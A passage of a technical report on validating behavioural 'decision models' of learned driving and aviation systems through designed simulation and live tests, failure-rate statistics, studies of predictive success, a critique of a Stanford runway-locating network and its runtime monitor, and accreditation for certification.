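Porter and colleagues want testers to validate a decision model by repeatedly trying to prove it wrong in traffic, bad weather and poor light. A correct prediction is good evidence for the model only if a wrong model would probably have failed the same test.

A team tries to reject hopeless designs before it runs any live tests.

### Screening out methods that must fail

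In early screening, a team assesses the decision-making method that the model describes. The team can rely on expert judgement, a comparison with a proven method or a crude simulation.

An expert may need only a one-sentence description to predict that a system will fail, for example that a car finds the road's edge by its painted line but has to drive on gravel. Researchers in DARPA's explainable-AI programme similarly found that some game-playing programs used strategies that obviously would not work outside the training set. Experts who know little about the network can also judge its training task, because strategies learned on a simplified task seldom transfer to a harder one. For example, vision systems trained on flat, still pictures often fail to recognise objects from new angles, while systems trained on moving three-dimensional scenes do not have this problem. If a drone recognises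 lorries by their outline from the side, an expert can predict without a test flight that it will have trouble recognising them from above.

To compare methods, a team needs one with a good record. In 2020 Porter and colleagues knew of no such record for AI systems, so they turned to people and animals. In their navigation example, a method that should work nearly everywhere is to track where objects are, predict where they will be, and choose a path that avoids them. A system's resemblance to this human method is weak evidence, because a car can fit the description and still lose track of cyclists in the rain. The resemblance is a reason to continue testing, but it doesn't replace any tests.

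A crude simulation may not need a vehicle. In Model 2, the car turns away where the ground rises, so the team can use a map that records which road edges have a kerb or bank. The model predicts that the car will fail at edges with neither, which in the earlier example were one in a thousand in the kerbed district and one in five in the mountains. If the outcome also depends on other road users, the team can simulate simple agents that follow written rules, though that simulation also needs some validation. Porter and colleagues mention automated tools that search for situations in which a system fails, but these suit rule-based systems better than neural networks.

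Before a team sends a car back to its designers because of a decision model's prediction, it can test that prediction once on the car itself. This reduces the risk of rejecting a good car because the model is wrong. For the car that supposedly follows painted lines, an hour on a closed gravel track would be enough.

### Alternating between simulation and live tests

A team can work around the circular dependency between the simulator and the decision model by alternating between simulation and live tests, correcting both models as it goes.

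The Department of Defense describes such a cycle in its 2025 guidebook. The team starts with one component, such as an object detector and its camera, and runs a very large number of cheap tests. It then excludes the conditions in which the component is certain to fail or succeed, because more tests there would add little evidence, and runs a few accurate, expensive tests in the rest. If the results agree with the cheap tests, the team adds components or harder conditions and starts again. If they disagree, it finds and corrects the flaw, then repeats the earlier tests. The team needs both kinds of test because methods that cover many situations have to simplify them, and the most accurate tests cover very few.

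According to the guidebook, simulations that run faster than real time can examine trillions of scenarios. Some simulators are far too slow for this. The scenarios that Foster and colleagues ran in CARLA took about 13 minutes each, so a trillion of them would take about 25 million years of computing. By the guidebook's own account, some decision software also works properly only in real time. For such systems, even the "large" batch is a small sample, and the team relies more on the decision model to infer what would happen in the scenarios it didn't run.

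When a team tests the same situation in simulation and live, it has three results to compare: the decision model's prediction, the simulated behaviour and the live behaviour. For a yes-or-no decision, at least two of them will always agree.

| Pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| All three agree | None found |
| Simulation and live test agree, prediction differs | The decision model is wrong |
| Prediction and simulation agree, live test differs | The simulator lacks something the network responds to |
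| Prediction and live test agree, simulation differs | The simulator contains something that is absent from the real scene |

If only the live test differs, a decision model obtained in that simulator probably needs correcting too. A fault in one run can also produce any of these patterns, so the team should repeat the test before changing anything.

Porter and colleagues recommend a safety layer for live tests, such as TACE, software that the US Air Force was developing to take control of a drone if the drone breaks a set limit. For an early prototype, a person with a remote control can do the same job. However, a takeover cuts the test short, so if the safety layer stops a car three metres from an artificial cliff, the team can't tell whether the car would have turned at two metres. The team can avoid this problem by recording the car's planned path and testing predictions about the plan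 instead of the car's movement. For example, they could predict that the planned path will still cross the edge when the car is five metres away.

Testers could also run risky tests on a small, cheap vehicle that uses the same software. The guidebook warns that small platforms may not behave like the full-sized system. For example, a lower camera would make a kerb look taller.

### Choosing tests that separate rival models

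Many tests that a car could fail are still useless for choosing between decision models. Suppose a team is undecided between Model 1, in which the car responds to the end of the road, and Model 2, in which it responds to the rise in the ground. The team can update its odds after each test:

odds after = odds before × P(result | Model 2) / P(result | Model 1)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test results under one model divided by their probability under the other. At an edge with a kerb, both models predict with probability 0.98 that the car stays on the road. The probability of fifty passes in a row is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, under either model. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the fifty passes do not change the odds of one model against the other.

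At a cliff without a kerb, Model 1 predicts a 0.02 probability that the car will drive off, and Model 2 predicts 0.95. If the car drives off in a simulation, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 in favour of Model 2. From even prior odds, this raises the probability of Model 2 to 47.5/48.5, or about 98%. If the car turns away instead, the ratio is 0.98/0.05 = 19.6 in favour of Model 1, whose probability rises from 50% to about 95%.

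These percentages assume that one of the two models is true and that the simulator is sound. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator renders the drop so badly that any car would drive off. The probability of a failure under Model 1 is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, and the likelihood ratio falls from 47.5 to about 14. Repeating the simulation hardly helps, because the same rendering error would recur in every run. Under these assumptions, no number of repeats can push the ratio above about 18. To become more confident, the team needs a different simulator or a live test.

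Before running a test, the team can calculate how much it should expect to learn. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. For an event with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measured in bits. It is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. For two equally likely models that predict failure with probabilities f₁ and f₂,

expected gain = H((f₁ + f₂)/2) − (H(f₁) + H(f₂))/2

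The largest possible gain is 1 bit, which would settle the choice. The table also includes an invented test with a very low kerb, which a car that relies on the rise would sometimes miss.

| Test | Failure under Model 1 | Failure under Model 2 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge with a normal kerb | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 bits |
| Edge with a very low kerb | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.12 bits |
| Cliff without a kerb | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.79 bits |

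The cliff is by far the best test in a simulator. In a live trial, the team might prefer several runs at low kerbs, which each provide less information but don't endanger the car.

In a sequential design, the team updates the odds after each result, recalculates the gains and chooses the next test. Once Model 2 has reached 98%, only about 0.14 bits of uncertainty remain between the two models. Another run at the cliff would add little, so the team should test other rival models, such as one in which the car follows the painted line.

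Porter and colleagues point out that the US military already uses designed experiments, but designs them to limit statistical error and detect effects. They recommend studying other criteria, including entropy and the Akaike information criterion, a score for choosing between models. They also want testers to plan adaptively, whereas programmes often design large test events years in advance. Technical difficulties remain, such as screening factors that are categories, like the type of road surface, rather than quantities.

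The expected gain also depends on which rival models the team has listed. If they all make the same prediction for a test, the formula gives that test a value of zero, even if the car would do something that none of them predicts. A team should therefore reserve some live tests for situations drawn at random.

### How good is good enough

An overall pass mark can hide the conditions in which a decision model fails. Suppose a team has compared 1,000 predictions with live behaviour and got these invented results:

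| Condition | Predictions | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 700 | 7 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.1% |
| Rain, daylight | 200 | 8 | 4% | 1.7% to 7.7% |
| Night | 100 | 15 | 15% | 9% to 24% |

The model's overall error rate of 3% would pass a 5% limit, but the model is wrong about one night-time situation in seven. An authority could accept it for dry days and reject it for nights. The result for rain is too uncertain to show whether the model meets the limit. The limit should depend on how the model is used and which errors it makes. Wrongly predicting that a car will stop is usually worse than wrongly predicting that it won't. The intervals assume that the runs within each condition are independent and typical of that condition.

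Porter and colleagues also want the verdict to vary by condition. They propose what they call Bayesian discrepancy modelling, which they describe as a way to validate simulators. The same calculation works for a decision model that predicts a quantity. In its usual form, it separates the difference between prediction and reality into two parts:

live result = prediction + δ + random error

where δ is the systematic discrepancy in a given condition. The team starts with a probability distribution for δ, updates it with the live results, and calculates the probability that δ is small enough to accept.

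For example, suppose a model predicts how far from the road's end the car starts to turn, and the team can accept a discrepancy, δ, of up to 1 metre. Before the live tests, the team assumes that δ follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The random error in each run has a standard deviation of 1 metre. On dry roads, four live runs differ from the prediction by 0.3 metres on average, which gives a 93% probability that δ is acceptable. On wet roads, a single run differs by 1.5 metres, and the probability is 40%. On snow there are no runs, and the probability is 38%. The wet-road and snow figures are almost the same, but the wet run suggests the model is wrong, whereas the snow figure reflects only a lack of data.

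This method requires the runs within each condition to be typical, but the team need not choose the conditions at random. The results also depend on the starting distribution, especially where there are few runs. Analysts usually add the assumption that similar conditions have similar discrepancies, so they can use tests on dry and wet roads to help estimate the discrepancy on damp ones. This assumption would mislead a team that has tested only at kerbs. If the analysis doesn't include the rise in the ground as a factor, it will treat a cliff like any other road edge and calculate a small discrepancy there.

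Some teams want a bound on the failure rate q instead. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ, the probability of n successes in a row, to 5% and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 successes and no failures, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 474 tests to support the same claim.

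A failure here can mean either that the car behaved badly or that the model's prediction was wrong. If the team uses Model 2 to predict 300 crashes at 300 cliffs and they all happen, every prediction was correct even though the car failed each time.

The bound is valid only if the tests are independent random draws from the conditions in which people will use the system. If the 300 runs consist of 30 repeats on each of ten roads, and the road largely determines the result, the team really has ten tests, and the bound is about 26% instead of 1%. A random sample of roads in a kerbed district also can't support a claim about mountain roads. The team has to restart the count if it changes the network or a decision model whose predictions it is counting.

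Tests chosen to be informative are not a random sample either, so the bound does not apply to them. Three hundred successes on deliberately difficult edge cases don't give a failure rate for ordinary driving unless the team knows how often each kind of case occurs there. The team therefore needs two sets of tests, one chosen to distinguish between rival models and one drawn at random to estimate how often the surviving model is wrong.

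### Diagnosing a failed prediction

When a prediction fails, the team should first check that it ran the test it had planned. Foster and colleagues describe how the two can differ in CARLA. The simulator cannot place a pedestrian or vehicle in an occupied spot, so a scene may contain fewer of them than the tester specified. By default, CARLA does not record how many it placed. A team that planned to test a crowded crossing could therefore blame its decision model for a wrong prediction without knowing that the simulated crossing was half empty.

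Even if the test was sound, the decision model may not be at fault for a failed prediction. Suppose a team has accepted Model 2, and on a wet evening the car drives over a kerb 12 centimetres high. The log might show a sensor fault, where the laser scanner returned nothing, or an actuator fault, where the software ordered a turn but the wheels did not move. If a loose cable caused the fault, the failure is not evidence against the decision model. But if the scanner fails whenever it rains, the team can't keep excusing the failures, because the model doesn't predict what the car will do in rain. The team must either include the scanner's limits in the model or exclude rain from the conditions the model covers.

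An error in perception is harder to recognise. In a modular car, the log might contain good laser returns but a perceived rise of only 2 centimetres. The rule for turning could be right even though the car did not turn. To check, the team can replay the recording, change the perceived rise to 12 centimetres and see whether the planned path now turns away. Porter and colleagues suggest working backwards through the stages, varying the recorded data at each one. With a monolithic network, the team has to edit the recorded images or laser returns instead.

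If the perceived rise was correct, the decision model is probably wrong. The team can then examine the residuals, which are the differences between observed and predicted behaviour. For example, if residuals are small on dry roads but large on wet ones at the same heights and speeds, this suggests that the model is missing a factor related to wet roads, perhaps reflections. Wet recordings may also be darker, so the team should then vary the wetness alone.

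The model may instead include the right factors but combine them wrongly. For example, the car might turn only for higher kerbs when it is going faster. The residuals would then be largest for low kerbs at high speed, and the team would need to add an interaction term for height and speed. Foster and colleagues describe an interaction in CARLA, where extra pedestrians delay traffic more on busy roads because more vehicles have to stop.

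Adding terms always improves the fit to old data, so the team needs a reason to stop. One option is the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of constants in the model and L is the probability it gives to the observed results. Lower is better. If one extra constant raises ln L from −60 to −55, the AIC falls by 8 and the term is probably worth keeping. If ln L rises only to −59.5, the AIC increases by 1 and the simpler model is preferable.

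The Department of Defense advises testers to compare the spread of live and simulated results as well as their averages. A model might predict the car's average turning point correctly while the actual turning points vary twice as much as predicted, and late turns are the dangerous ones. Extra spread can also indicate that the model is missing a factor that varies from run to run.

A team that has spent months on a decision model may be tempted to blame every failed prediction on a sensor fault. To guard against this, it can decide beforehand what evidence in the log would justify discounting a wrong prediction. It should also inspect the logs of some successful predictions, since Porter and colleagues note that a bad method of deciding occasionally succeeds and a good one occasionally fails. If the team revises the model, it has to test the new version on new cases. The wet kerb prompted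 the revision, so getting that case right is no longer evidence for the model.

### Studies of predictive success

Few researchers have used an explanation to predict a learned system's behaviour in new conditions and then checked the predictions. Most of those studies were on language models or very small networks. The study closest to a tester's problem is on robot arms, and its predictor is not a decision model.

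Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predicted how often trained robot arms would succeed after a change in their surroundings. They took camera images from ordinary runs and used an image generator to edit them, for instance by adding a person near the table. They then ran the arm's network on the edited images and measured how far its activations were from those for ordinary images. If the distance exceeded a threshold, they counted the image as an anomaly. The prediction was

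success rate ≈ 1 − share of anomalies

with the threshold set so that the formula gave the right answer in ordinary conditions.

More than 500 trials on real hardware tested the predictions for two networks in twelve changed conditions. The predicted and actual success rates differed by 0.10 on average for one network and 0.19 for the other. If the trials were spread evenly, each network had only about 21 in each condition. With so few trials, the measured success rate would differ from the true one by roughly 0.05 to 0.09 through chance alone, so an average error of 0.10 is close to the best that such an experiment could show, while an error of 0.19 is large enough to matter.

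Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, although the network had trained on objects in many different positions. A person standing close to the table made hardly any difference. The method correctly predicted that changing the height would do much more harm. Majumdar and colleagues then collected more training data in the three conditions where the method predicted the worst performance, and success rates there rose by a factor of two to seven.

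However, the method predicts trouble when a scene produces unusual activations in the network, and does not identify what the network is responding to. It could therefore miss the cliff. A network that represents only the rise in the ground would have nearly the same activations at a cliff as on open road. The method would then find no anomaly and predict that the car will be fine, whereas a correct decision model would predict the crash.

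Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) describe a close parallel to the kerb problem in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. In every training example, the rules "there are equally many opening and closing brackets" and "the brackets are properly nested" gave the same answer. The rules give different answers for a string such as ")(", which has one of each bracket but in the wrong order. All the networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but they followed different rules on 1,000 unfamiliar ones.

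The researchers tried to predict each network's rule from its attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, using only familiar strings. Some heads consistently distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. In a second experiment, with 79 networks that turned English statements into questions, an attention pattern also predicted which rule each network followed.

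The heads did not necessarily cause the behaviour they predicted. In the bracket task, some types of head worked against the nesting rule. In the question task, disabling the relevant heads did not change the behaviour on unfamiliar sentences. Li and colleagues conclude that an internal pattern can be a useful sign without being part of the mechanism. But they could establish which signs go with which rule because they had many networks trained for the same task, whereas a tester usually has only one.

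Li and colleagues also found that some of the one-layer networks classified unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone, a rule they did not use on familiar strings. The researchers suspect that this rule is left over from an early stage of training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar data. A decision model could therefore pass every check on familiar inputs and still be wrong about unfamiliar ones, because the network uses a different rule for them.

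*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides further support for causal models. The paper tests two methods of predicting whether a language model's answers will be correct in tasks such as manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method checks whether the network has computed the key variables of a causal account, and the other makes predictions from the values of those variables. On unfamiliar kinds of input, both did better than methods based on features chosen without regard to cause.

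The two studies are compatible because Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many networks had learned, while Huang and colleagues predicted whether individual answers would be right. The second task is closer to that of a tester, who wants to know when a particular system will fail. In both studies, the researchers knew the correct rule for the task, but nobody has such a rule for driving.

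Researchers have also tested whether language models' written explanations help anyone predict the models' behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a design that testers could copy. A predictor first receives a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the model's new answer. It then predicts again after also receiving the model's explanation of its first answer. Any improvement is due to the explanation. This is essentially the utility measure that Barez and colleagues propose.

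Studies conflict on whether a model's explanations help to predict its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they did for leading models across seven subject areas. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which concerns unusual behaviour and mistakes, explanations from two Qwen models did not improve the accuracy of any of five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. The studies differed in both the models and the kinds of case they used, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. The unusual cases are more relevant to testers.

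The predictor in these experiments is often another language model, which is cheaper than recruiting people. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a predictor can bypass the explanation, so its accuracy may be a poor measure of the explanation's quality. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses human predictors. In a trial for a car, the predictors would need to be the engineers or operators who will rely on the decision model. Some would predict the car's behaviour in new conditions with the model and some without it, and the team would then run the car to check their predictions. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for a car or an aircraft.

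## A worked case: a neural network that locates runways

In May 2026, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues at Stanford published *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, an attempt to show how a neural network for landing aircraft makes its decisions. The work responds to European guidance on machine learning in aviation. They trained a network to locate a runway in a camera image, sorted its internal features into two groups, and calculated how much the output relies on each group. Their conclusion amounts to a simple decision model in which the network finds the runway mostly from structure, such as edges and markings, and only a little from incidental appearance, such as colour or haze.

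### The task and the network

The network receives an image from an approaching aircraft and estimates where the runway's four corners are in it. Other software can then calculate the camera's position from those corners and the runway's real dimensions. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. Valentin and colleagues estimate that an error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres, mostly along the line of approach.

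The network is a vision transformer, which divides the image into square patches and passes information between them. The image is 224 pixels wide and high and each patch is 14, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 patches. After the last transformer layer, each patch p has a vector hₚ of 384 activations. A small output layer converts these vectors into the position of a corner:

ℓₚ = w · hₚ

αₚ = exp(ℓₚ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ₂₅₆))

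corner = α₁c₁ + … + α₂₅₆c₂₅₆

Here cₚ is the centre of patch p, and each of the four corners has its own vector w. The estimate is a weighted average of patch centres. If two neighbouring patches have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate lies 5.6 pixels from the first centre towards the second.

The team deliberately kept the output layer small, with only 4 × 384 = 1,536 parameters, so that it could do little computation itself. The earlier layers therefore have to do nearly all the computation needed to find the runway, and their results have to appear in the patch activations, where the team can analyse them.

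### Images from four sources

The training and test images are synthetic and come from LARDv2, a dataset that Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues built for research on automatic landing (*LARD 2.0*, 2026). They wrote lists of aircraft positions and used several programs to render the view from each. Valentin and colleagues used images from four of these sources: the flight simulator X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. Bougacha and colleagues reserved about half of the airports for testing, so that the test runways would not appear in the training images.

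Valentin and colleagues made the task easier in two ways. They assumed that another system had already roughly located the runway, and simulated this by drawing random crops of each image until one contained the whole runway. About 64% of the images come from airports with parallel runways, so they also painted a small coloured square in the corner of the image to indicate whether the network should locate the left, right or centre one.

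The median error on test images was 1.9 pixels, just under the two-pixel level. The mean was 4.4 pixels, which the team attributes to a minority of images in which the runway is heavily obscured or partly out of frame. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) report in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* that an earlier network from the same group had a mean error of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, but they used an older dataset limited to airports with one runway and split its images at random. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, avoid random splits because images of the same runway are so similar that the test set would not be independent of the training set.

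### Contentful and stylistic elements

The team fitted a sparse dictionary of 512 elements to the patch activations using K-SVD, an older alternative to the sparse autoencoder. K-SVD alternates between finding the best combination of elements for each patch and adjusting the elements to reduce the remaining error. Each patch can have at most eight active elements. Element j has a fixed pattern dⱼ and, in each patch, a strength zⱼ, which is zero when the element is inactive.

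For each element, they measured the share of patches in which it was active, separately for each image source. They then calculated the coefficient of variation:

CV = (standard deviation of the four shares) / (mean of the four shares)

An element active in 9%, 10%, 10% and 11% of patches has a CV of about 0.07. One active in 1%, 1%, 1% and 13% has a CV of 1.3. The team called the half of the elements with the lower CVs contentful and the other half stylistic. They reasoned that all four sources show runways, while colours and textures differ from source to source.

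As a check, they looked at the patches that most activated some of the elements. Contentful elements responded to threshold markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon, while stylistic elements responded to rendering artefacts and background textures. They published four examples of each kind from a set they describe as slightly curated, so the examples illustrate the idea but don't show how often it holds.

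The reliance score for element j is

scoreⱼ = ‖W dⱼ‖ × mean of |zⱼ|

where W contains the four vectors w. The first factor measures how strongly the element feeds into the output layer. The second is the element's average activity over all patches, which depends on how often it is active and how strongly. The team added up the scores of the contentful elements and divided by the total for all elements.

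They did this for five training runs of two kinds of network. One kind started from DINOv2-S, a network already trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. The other started from random weights and trained for twice as long.

| Starting point | Contentful share of reliance | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 81.7% (±5.4) | 4.4 pixels | 1.9 pixels |
| Random weights | 79.8% (±4.4) | 7.4 pixels | 3.2 pixels |

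Valentin and colleagues write in the abstract that the output layer places "almost all of its linear weight" on contentful elements, but in their table nearly a fifth of the reliance falls on stylistic ones. The reliance score also depends on activity, so the percentage isn't a share of the weights alone.

The two kinds of network have almost the same contentful share, although one makes much larger errors. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the share cannot explain this difference. They still suggest that both kinds perform well because they rely on contentful elements, but there is no evidence for this without a network that performs badly and has a low share to compare them with.

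### Problems with the reliance score

Valentin and colleagues calculated reliance from the weights and the recorded activations. They did not change any internal value to see whether the estimated corners moved. The score therefore supports their decision model only if it accurately predicts what such an intervention would show, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

Splitting the elements at the median makes half of them contentful whatever the network has learned, so even an untrained network would appear to have separated content from style. The criterion also measures whether an element is equally common in the four sources, not whether it relates to runways. Because the sources render the same airports, an element that responds to the harbour beside one airport could be equally active in all four and count as contentful. For a similar task, *Towards a Framework for Deep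 Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) instead defines content as the aircraft's sideways offset and rotation relative to the runway, and treats the choice of runway and the time of day as style.

Frequently active elements get high reliance scores because of how the score is calculated. They don't automatically count as contentful, because dividing by the mean removes the overall level of activity, but they are probably still more likely to. An element that is active in nearly every patch can't vary much between sources, whereas a rare one may depend on a texture that only one source contains. If the output layer gave neither group more weight, and contentful elements were active 4.5 times as often as stylistic ones at the same strength, the contentful elements' share of reliance would be 4.5/5.5, or 82%. Valentin and colleagues do not report how active each group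 is or what share a random output layer would produce.

An element can have a high score and no effect on the estimated corner. The weights αₚ depend only on the differences between patches, so an element that is equally strong in all 256 patches adds the same amount to every ℓₚ and doesn't change the estimate. Such an element would have a CV of zero and count as contentful. An element that marks the corners might be active in only four patches. At a strength of 5 in those patches, its average activity is 0.08, while an element with a constant strength of 0.5 averages 0.5. If both feed equally strongly into the output layer, the constant element scores about six times higher.

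For the same reasons, the 18% stylistic reliance can't be converted into a level of risk. It is an average over patches that mostly show background, and a small contribution in the wrong place can matter a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that ℓ is 5 higher at the true corner than at a patch 140 pixels away, and that no other patch has any weight. The distant patch then has 0.7% of the weight and shifts the estimate by 0.9 pixels. If unusual light activates a stylistic element that raises ℓ at the distant patch by 1, the error grows to 2.5 pixels, past the two-pixel level.

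Some stylistic elements may also detect runways, but only in images from one source, for example by responding to edges as X-Plane draws them. Relying on these does no harm in X-Plane, but images from a real camera might not activate them. Bougacha and colleagues found that networks trained only on X-Plane images detected runways well in X-Plane and poorly in every other source.

### The monitor and its test

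The team also built a monitor to run during flight and reject images in which too few of the right elements are active. It takes an average of the patch activations, weighted by αₚ, and finds up to eight dictionary elements that reproduce this average. It then calculates

P(image is usable) = σ(b + β₁a₁ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂)

where aⱼ is 1 if element j is active and 0 otherwise, and σ converts any number into a probability. The constant b cannot be positive and the β's cannot be negative, so each active element can only make acceptance more likely. Training also penalised large β's, which reduced most of them to zero. In the setting that the team chose as an illustration, 34 elements remained (±6), and 78% of these (±8) were contentful.

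The monitor had an AUROC of 0.96 (±0.01) on images that were not used to fit it. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen usable image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unusable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC differs from the share of images the monitor classifies correctly, which depends on the chosen threshold. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 that rejected 1% of usable images would catch only about 56% of unusable ones.

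The test was also easy, because the team made the unusable images by cropping the originals so that all four runway corners were outside the frame. The monitor had to detect only that there were no corners to find. The test did not measure how many errors the monitor catches in a more dangerous case, when the runway is clearly in the image but the network estimates its corners wrongly. The team also did not compare the monitor with simpler ones on the same images.

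Valentin and colleagues call an unusable image "out-of-model-scope" and present the notion as new. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues had already used the term in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) for any input that a network gets wrong. In experiments on image classifiers, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. In most cases it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs.

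Dario and colleagues ran a harder test with a different network and monitor. Their network, which draws a box around the runway, was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 images. A monitor of its internal activations caught about a fifth of these errors and wrongly rejected 6.6% of all images. They then added two more monitors, one checking the aircraft's position and the other checking image properties such as brightness. Together the three monitors caught about half of the errors but wrongly rejected 31% of all images, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for safety-critical use. These results show how much harder it is to detect wrong answers than missing runways, though they can't be used to predict how well the Stanford monitor would do.

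A geometric check can detect some wrong answers without any account of how the network works. Valentin, Katz and colleagues calculate the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the estimated corners, and reject the estimate if the fit is poor. Four corners provide eight coordinates, while position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two extra numbers for checking consistency. The check clearly detected cases in which the far end of the runway was misplaced by 184 metres. It can fail if all the corners are wrong in the same way, because the estimate may then fit another possible position perfectly. The 2026 study proposes combining its monitor with checks on the output.

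### Turning the result into a decision model

The result is still a very incomplete decision model. It identifies two broad groups of features but no specific causes, and it doesn't predict how the estimate will change if, say, the threshold markings have worn away. The small output layer makes the last step easy to analyse, but the hard part of the decision happens in the earlier layers. An element that means "a runway corner is here" is almost the answer already, and the earlier layers might have derived it from the markings, from the contrast between tarmac and grass, or from a fence that usually stands beyond the end of a runway.

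Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their four sources may not vary enough in style. If all four share a property such as clear skies, elements that respond to it will wrongly count as contentful. This is a realistic concern, since Bougacha and colleagues included only images with optimal weather. Valentin and colleagues also call the median threshold a simple choice, note that they studied only one task and one architecture, and leave causal tests to future work. They want a formal specification of which elements should be contentful, an analysis of what the dictionary misses, and a check that the results are stable after retraining.

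The following experiments would test their decision model, mostly with data and tools that already exist:

1. **Baselines.** Calculate the contentful share for random output layers and for an untrained network. If these also give about 80%, the published figure says nothing about what the network learned.
2. **Reconstruction.** Replace the patch activations with the dictionary's approximation and measure the corner errors again. The dictionary reproduces over 90% of the variance in the kind of patches used to fit it, but the robot policy OpenVLA failed almost completely with reconstructions of similar quality.
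3. **Removal.** Subtract all the stylistic elements and measure how far each corner moves. Then do the same with random sets of elements that are equally active. Only the small output layer has to run again, so the team could test every element on every image at little cost. It should report the worst cases as well as the average.
4. **Interchange.** Take the same view from two sources and swap only the stylistic elements. The decision model predicts that the corners will stay in place. Swapping the contentful elements between two different views should instead move the corners to where they are in the other view.
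5. **Edited images.** Fade the markings, blur the edges of the tarmac or change the surroundings, with a written prediction for each edit. This is the only experiment of the five so far that tests what the earlier layers respond to.
6. **Repetition.** Fit the dictionary to training images instead of test images, repeat the analysis for several retrained networks, and check whether elements with the same apparent meaning end up in the same group.
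7. **New conditions.** Predict the errors in images from Microsoft's Flight Simulator, the fifth source in LARDv2, which the study did not use and which can also render clouds and darkness. Then do the same for real landings, using the hand-labelled footage in *LARD* (2023), the first version of the dataset. The monitor should face the same images, with a score for the wrong estimates it catches and the good ones it rejects.

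## Using the model as evidence for certification

Even if a decision model passes experiments like those proposed for the runway network, an authority must still decide whether testers and certifiers may rely on that model for a specific use. This decision is called accreditation. The model then supplies only part of the evidence for certification, which covers the whole system.

### Accrediting a decision model

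In US defence, the nearest existing procedure is for accrediting simulators. According to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, Instruction 5000.61 applies to all models, simulations and associated data that support the Department's decisions. Teams must verify and validate them throughout their life cycles, and an authority must accredit them. Read literally, the instruction covers a decision model that a test team uses to justify omitting some tests. The military standard MIL-STD-3022 provides templates for the paperwork.

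The authority that accredits a model should be the one that answers for the decision the model supports. If the model determines which roads a car may use, that is the body that opens or closes the roads. The developer and the team that obtained the model both have reasons to want it accepted. The authority needs a written record, and for Model 2, in which the car responds to a rise in the ground, an invented one might look like this:

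| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | Deciding which roads to close to the car |
| System | Network version 4.2, with the sensors and planner used in the tests |
| Conditions | Dry roads, daylight, up to 50 km/h |
| Model | The car turns away where the ground rises by at least 10 cm |
| Evidence | Pairs of recordings with and without the rise; live tests on randomly chosen roads |
| Known errors | Four wrong predictions, all beside parked vehicles |
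| Rivals not ruled out | The car may also use the painted line |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Any change to the weights or sensors; use outside the stated conditions |

Reporting the surviving rival models helps the authority see where a model that looks correct could fail, for instance on a road where the paint has worn off. A team may be tempted to omit these rivals because they make its model look unfinished.

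Porter and colleagues expect that a system may need different decision models over its life. Early tests may require a more detailed model than the final test before full production, so each model would need its own accreditation.

### The model's place in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. If the argument is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. European engineers have used safety cases for decades, and UK regulation requires them for nuclear energy, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021).

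A common format divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stays on the road". Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the parts of safety cases for AI. A decision model fits this format because the paper's types of evidence include mechanistic evidence, as well as test results, formal methods and operational data, and its types of argument include causal explanation.

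Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, wrote a reusable argument for one particular claim, that a machine-learning model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The developer supports the claim by showing three things:

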